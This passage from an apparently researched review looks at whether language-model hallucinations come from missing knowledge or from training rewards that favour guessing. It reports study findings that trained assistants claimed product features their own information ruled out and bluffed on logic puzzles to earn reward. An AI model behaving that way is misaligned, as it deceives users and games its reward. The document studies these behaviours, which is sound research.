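Many of these experiments trained a model in one area and tested it in another. Gao and colleagues trained their models only on general-knowledge questions but also tested them on biomedical questions, a science exam, varied reasoning tasks and school mathematics. The table gives Llama's guessing rate and accuracy before and after training with the fixed three-way reward. The guessing rates are calculated from their figures.

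| Test | Guessing rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90% → 18% | 38.7% → 34.9% |
| TriviaQA | 95% → 16% | 71.6% → 61.4% |
| Biomedical questions | 99% → 7% | 55.8% → 39.0% |
| Science exam | 98% → 36% | 81.7% → 71.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 94% → 40% | 64.3% → 53.4% |
| School mathematics | 97% → 79% | 83.7% → 85.5% |

Before the training, the model guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer, whatever the subject. Afterwards, its guessing rate ranged from 7% to 79% across subjects, although the training had used a single reward and a single kind of question. A difference in guessing rates between two domains is therefore not proof that a developer rewarded answers differently in each. One possible reason for the spread is that a model can recognise an unfamiliar fact more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning. The model's guessing rate on biomedical questions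 was low after the training, but it also got 17 fewer of them in 100 right.

He and colleagues' results varied by subject too. For each accuracy target, they measured how far the accuracy of attempted answers fell below it, then averaged the shortfalls. For a larger model, Qwen3 30B, the average shortfall was zero on school mathematics and 0.2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. It was 21 points on AA-Omniscience and 37 points on a version of SimpleQA. When the model had to answer every SimpleQA question, it got only 8.3% right. A model that always answered with that accuracy would have an average shortfall of about 38 points, so training had made Qwen3 30B's attempted answers on SimpleQA hardly more reliable.

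The training reduced the damage from wrong answers on SimpleQA because the model abstained more often. He and colleagues suggest that confidence control can help less on such questions because the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. Missing knowledge explains the low accuracy but not why the model answered. Its training had taught it to recognise likely errors much better in some subjects than in others.

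### Human ratings and the models that predict them

Where software can't check the answers, as in much everyday conversation, developers often train models with human ratings or with a reward model that predicts those ratings. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to one that honestly expresses doubt, this training can reward guessing even without a binary score.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers underestimated how many factual errors responses contained, especially when the responses sounded assertive. Asking a model to sound less assertive also increased refusals, which the study counted as errors, from 3.5% to 24% of responses. A developer who relied on such ratings could penalise caution both by overlooking errors in confident answers and by marking down refusals.

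More recent reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five of them pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The experiment did not test plain abstentions.

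The evidence on length is more mixed. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on short correct solutions to mathematics problems (about 171 words on average), long correct solutions (about 477 words) and wrong solutions. An older reward model favoured the long solutions. Several newer ones favoured the short solutions, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias. We can therefore no longer assume that reward models encourage long answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

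A bias in a reward model also doesn't always appear in the chatbot trained with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. Without any adjustment to the reward, the chatbot's stated confidence and accuracy didn't change. When the researchers subtracted points for length, its responses became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA.

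The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change, which suggests that it lost little knowledge. Removing an expression of doubt makes a response shorter, which may be one reason confidence rose. Whatever the reason, a reward that isn't based on confidence can still affect it. The model was small and the training run was short, so training it for much longer with the unadjusted reward could still have made it overconfident.

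*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of how a model behaves with and without the relevant fact. In its simulated shopping conversations, a customer wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant is privately told that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or nothing about the feature. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after training on ratings of users' immediate satisfaction, and used another language model to classify what the assistant claimed.

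| The assistant's information | Claimed the product had the feature | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

Because the information was in the prompt, Liang and colleagues could keep it the same before and after training. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain why the assistant claimed a feature that its information ruled out, or why it did so nearly six times as often after training. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether the assistant had become worse at reading the information. They concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

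The increase was 64 percentage points when the feature wasn't mentioned and 56 when the product lacked it. Missing information therefore made the effect of the reward somewhat stronger, but the effect was large in both cases. The comparison covers one model before and after training, not two models trained with different rewards, so other aspects of the training could have caused some of the change.

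Claims without evidence increased by 55.6% in the shopping conversations, but by only about 9.4% in a test with 100 different assistant roles and 4.2% on political questions. Rewarding the assistant for satisfying shoppers may have taught it to make unsupported claims mainly about products.

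## Comparing domains when knowledge and reward differ together

The experiments that set a model's reward mostly trained it on one kind of question, while studies comparing domains usually observed neither the reward nor what the model knew.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the problem. It contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. For each one, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside coding, a claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.

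Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated on 84.0% of claims about research papers and 85.6% of claims about medical guidelines, but only 44.8% of legal claims. With web search, all three rates were between 29% and 33%, so access to sources seems to explain most of the gap between domains for this model. The gap with search was larger for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which hallucinated on 52.6% of research claims and 35.6% of legal claims. Search may help less with research papers than in other domains, because models often can't open the PDFs.

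The main studies differ in what they varied and what they observed:

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Unit | Knowledge observed? | Reward observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Court, prominence of case | Models, question types | Question | Only through prominence | No |
| Magesh and colleagues | Research tool | Questions | Response | Partly, from retrieved documents | No |
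| OpenAI, five domains | Subject | Model, source of prompts | Claim | No | No |
| Jackson and colleagues | Subject, model | Instructions, grader | Question | Through accuracy | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Subject, model, web search | Request for citations | Claim (response for coding) | No | No |
| Calderon and colleagues | Popularity of fact, model | Source of facts | Fact | Yes | No |
| Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Scoring rule in prompt | Weights, questions | Question | Same weights throughout | Stated, not trained |
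| Naboulsi | Subject, prominence of source, training stage, prompt | Mix of questions | Response | Only through prominence | Only through training stage |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward in training | Starting models, training questions | Question | Through accuracy | Yes |
| Che and colleagues | Reward in training | Test questions | Question | Yes, by forcing answers | Yes |

### One error rate, several explanations

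Let K be the share of questions a model can answer, m its error rate on those questions, and g the share of the remaining questions that it answers anyway. If all its answers to questions it can't answer are wrong, the share of questions it answers wrongly is

W = K × m + (1 − K) × g

The term g resembles the guessing rate, but the denominator of g includes only the questions the model can't answer. The guessing rate also counts questions the model could have answered but got wrong.

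Here are two invented domains with the same error rate:

| Domain | K | m | g | Errors on answerable questions | Errors on the rest | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2% | 24% | 26% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The model knows little and often abstains in domain A, while in domain B it knows a lot and rarely abstains. If A had B's K, its error rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 12%. If B had A's g, its rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 16%.

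The formula also shows where each remedy helps most. Raising K by one percentage point reduces error by g − m points, which is 0.35 in A and 0.8 in B. Lowering g by one point reduces error by 1 − K points, which is 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B. A one-point gain in K therefore reduces error more in B, where the model already knows more, because there it almost always guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

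Counting abstentions is enough to tell A from B. If the model never abstains on questions it can answer, it gets 38% right and abstains on 36% in A, against 72% and 2% in B. But a third domain, with a K of 0.9, an m of 0.2 and a g of 0.8, would produce the same counts as B, with 72% right, 26% wrong and 2% abstentions. Facts the model can't produce account for 18 of every 26 errors in B, but only 8 of every 26 in the third domain. Telling these two domains apart would require a separate test of knowledge, such as rewording the questions.

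Researchers often infer a cause from the rates alone. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models fabricated 26.6% of references in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. It attributes this order to how much of each field's literature is in models' training data, since AI papers are mostly free online and engineering papers are often behind paywalls. This explanation is plausible, but a higher g in engineering would produce the same order.

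Differences in g can be that large, at least between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), whose questions cover people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

### Why "which cause?" is an incomplete question

Suppose a model doesn't know when a court decided a case and invents a date. Knowing the date would have prevented the error, and so would training that rewarded abstention enough, because the model would then have said that it didn't know. It therefore makes no sense to ask which was the real cause, or to attribute 60% of the error to one and 40% to the other. We can still compare how many errors each change would prevent in a domain, and what drawbacks each would have.

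Researchers could test individual errors by asking each question again, once with the needed fact in the prompt and once, without it, using a model trained to abstain when uncertain. An error that disappears in both tests is probably a guess made without the needed knowledge. One that disappears only when the prompt includes the fact may come from false information in which the model has high confidence. One that disappears only with the retrained model suggests that the original model misread the fact but had some indication that its answer might be wrong.

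However, supplying the fact doesn't test whether the model lacked it, because a document can also help the model retrieve something it has stored. Kim and colleagues' rewording test is better for that purpose because it adds no information.

Errors on known facts may not be caused by rewards for answering. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined how popular facts crowd out less popular ones. For example, a model trained on far more instances of "Happy New Year" than "Happy Groundhog Day" may complete the rarer phrase wrongly. In Olmo, a model with public training data, the hallucination rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of how much more common the competing fact was. The effect appears in models that have only been pretrained, so it doesn't require rewards for answering. It raises m, and would do so most in domains full of similar names, such as drugs or court cases.

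### Partial knowledge and guessing

The terms of the formula also affect each other. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, half of them invented and half real but little known. The models abstained more often when the work was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known work leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worth trying, but too little to make it right. Partial knowledge would then raise g.

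If so, teaching a model more about a domain may not reduce its errors. Suppose new training data raises K in domain A from 0.4 to 0.6, but also teaches the model a little about the other questions, which raises g from 0.4 to 0.6. The error rate becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 27%, slightly higher than before.

Greater ability can also make a model less willing to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from a set of rules. A model always earned a small reward, b, for claiming without proof that the statement follows. It earned a larger reward, r, for showing that the statement doesn't follow, but only if a checker accepted the demonstration. If the checker accepts a share p of demonstrations, honesty earns more on average when p × r exceeds b.

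In one comparison, r was about 1.4 times b. The original model had a p of 0.66, so p × r was 0.92 times b, and none of three training runs kept it reliably honest. After practice raised p to 0.77, p × r was about 1.07 times b, and the model stayed honest in all three runs. The same reward led to bluffing or honesty depending on what the model could already do. The comparison used logic puzzles, and nobody has shown the same threshold for recalling facts about law or medicine.

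Rewards can also change a model's knowledge. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that a model was less likely to choose "None of the above" over its own wrong answer after training reinforced that answer. So a guess can become a false belief if a faulty grader rewards it, and a later penalty for guessing may not correct that belief.

### Other differences between domains

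Even if knowledge and rewards were the same everywhere, measured error rates could differ because researchers test each domain differently, including in how they select questions. HaluEval 2.0, the benchmark in *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), covers general knowledge and four specialist fields. ChatGPT made at least one false statement in 47.2% of its general-knowledge responses and 14.7% of its biomedical ones. But the researchers had chosen difficult general-knowledge questions on which ChatGPT was likely to hallucinate.

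The answer format also affects error rates. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would get 45% wrong on four-option questions, but about 60% wrong if it had to write the answers itself. Longer answers can also discourage abstention. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more on short questions than in open-ended conversations.

Domains with unequal hallucination rates can look equal when the rates are measured in different units. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 33.5% of individual claims for law and 32.2% of whole responses for coding. At that rate for law, if errors were independent, about 87% of legal responses with five claims would contain at least one hallucination.

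Changing the prompt can reorder the domains when hallucinations are counted per response but not when they are counted per claim. In HaluEval 2.0, adding synthetic sample answers to the prompt reduced the share of ChatGPT's general-knowledge responses with a false statement from 59.8% to 29.2%, which moved general knowledge from the worst of the five domains to the second best. The share of claims that were false barely changed, from 17.9% to 18.1%, so fewer responses contained a false statement probably because the responses became shorter.

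Instructions to abstain can have large effects. When Naboulsi added a line to some prompts saying that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of responses with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. AA-Omniscience encourages abstention and HalluHard requires citations, so comparing law on one benchmark with medicine on the other would partly measure the difference in instructions.

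Graders can also make different errors in different domains. Norman and colleagues used automated measures to score answers by GPT-3.5 and by human experts. The model seemed more prone to hallucination than a political consultant but much less prone than a physician. The physician's answers scored badly partly because doctors don't normally cite sources when talking to patients. In Naboulsi's study, the grading model tended to approve legal citations once it had confirmed that a case of that name existed, whereas paywalls often stopped it from checking medical ones.

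Differences between domains may shrink when researchers hold the format constant. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates did not clearly depend on domain across art, geography, history, research and science. Whether an item was little known or invented mattered much more. But they had only 50 questions of each type, so a rate near 50% had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

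### Substitutes for unpublished rewards

Developers rarely publish how they reward answers in each domain, so outsiders need a substitute measure. The guessing rate is the easiest to obtain, but it is a poor choice for explaining error rates because it is a component of them, and the two would be related even if rewards had no effect. The same reward can also lead a model to abstain at different rates in different domains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that, after one training method, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of questions about little-known entities and 27.5% of questions in a science exam.

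Kalai and colleagues' survey suggests that the scoring rules of public benchmarks vary too little between domains to serve as a substitute. The stage or type of training is another possible substitute. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, but Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it. Naboulsi's comparison of training stages has a further weakness, because most of the increase in fabricated citations had already appeared after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example responses and receives no reward.

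Researchers can instead state a reward in the prompt, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that models respond weakly to it. The response may also depend on the wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) expresses a 75% threshold in several ways, such as a three-point penalty for errors or 0.75 points for abstaining. If a model reacts differently to these, its behaviour depends on more than the incentive.

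Reward models are probably the best substitute where developers release them. A researcher could use the reward model to score a correct answer, a confident wrong answer and a plain abstention for questions from each domain. If wrong answers outscored abstentions by more in law than in medicine, that would be direct evidence of a difference in reward. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test, but with hedged answers instead of abstentions.

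A home-made reward model is less informative. Naboulsi trained one on surface features of citations, and it scored the output of fully trained models higher than that of pretrained ones in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. Its scores mainly reflected the number of citations, and a developer's reward may work quite differently.

Proxies for a model's knowledge can also fail. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models to give the standard numeric code for a medical concept. How often models invented a code was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with how often the concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Hospital notes are mostly private, so a concept's frequency in them may be a poor guide to its frequency in training data. A concept that is common in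 medicine can also have a code that rarely appears in print.

No published study appears to measure both knowledge and reward across several domains and report how they correlate with hallucination. Naboulsi's study comes closest, with 100 questions for each combination of three subjects and three levels of difficulty. Asking for citations raised fabrication more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained ones, and the difference was similar across subjects, at 42.5 percentage points for law, 48.5 for science and 48.9 for medicine. But the study used prominence as a proxy for knowledge and training stage as a proxy for reward.

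Separating the causes by correlation would be difficult even with perfect measurements. With six domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Knowledge and reward probably also vary together. Programming, for example, has both abundant public text and answers that software can check.

### An experiment that varies both

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, would avoid this problem. Researchers could invent court cases and drugs, so that no model had seen them in training, and write the same kind of short question about each. They could then randomly assign each fact to appear rarely or often in extra training text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a similar method with 100 invented people. It varied how often the text linked each person to a particular institution but kept the number of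 sentences per person constant. More frequent links strengthened the models' preference for that institution in all nine runs.

The researchers would then train four copies of the model. One would receive a binary reward in both domains, one a penalty for errors in both, and the other two a binary reward in one domain and a penalty in the other. The researchers would use the copies with mixed rewards to test whether a reward in law also affects answers in the other domain. It may, since Song and colleagues found that training on mathematics changed how often models abstained on factual questions.

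Suppose that frequent exposure raises K from 0.4 to 0.8, the penalty lowers g from 0.9 to 0.4, and m is always 0.05. Within each domain, the error rates would be:

| Exposure | Binary reward | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 56% | 26% |
| Frequent | 22% | 12% |

The two columns would match if only missing knowledge mattered, and the two rows would match if only rewards did. In this example, greater exposure reduces error by 34 points under the binary reward but by 14 under the penalty, so the effect of knowledge depends on the reward. With 500 questions in each cell, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about seven points, not counting variation between training runs.

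If a model still made more errors in law than in medicine with the same exposure and reward, something else about law would have to explain the difference, such as how easily the model confuses similar case names.

Reward training can change recall as well as guessing, so it should use different facts from the final test. To check whether K has changed, the researchers should force the model to answer about ten wordings of each test question before and after training. A control that rewards attempts at random would also help. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded some models' attempts with a probability equal to their starting success rate, regardless of whether the checker marked the answers correct. At first, this encouraged attempts as much as the real reward did, but the attempts didn't become more accurate.

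If the prompts also state a threshold, the researchers need to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes a suitable control, in which the prompts name different thresholds but the reward always uses 75%. The researchers would also need to test the penalty in a pilot run, to avoid a collapse into abstention like the one Zhang and colleagues saw.

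Such an experiment would show how much each factor can contribute, but not how much it contributes to the errors of an existing chatbot, which learned most of its facts in pretraining and was then trained with several kinds of reward. To measure that, a developer would have to repeat its model's later training with the rewards for two domains swapped.
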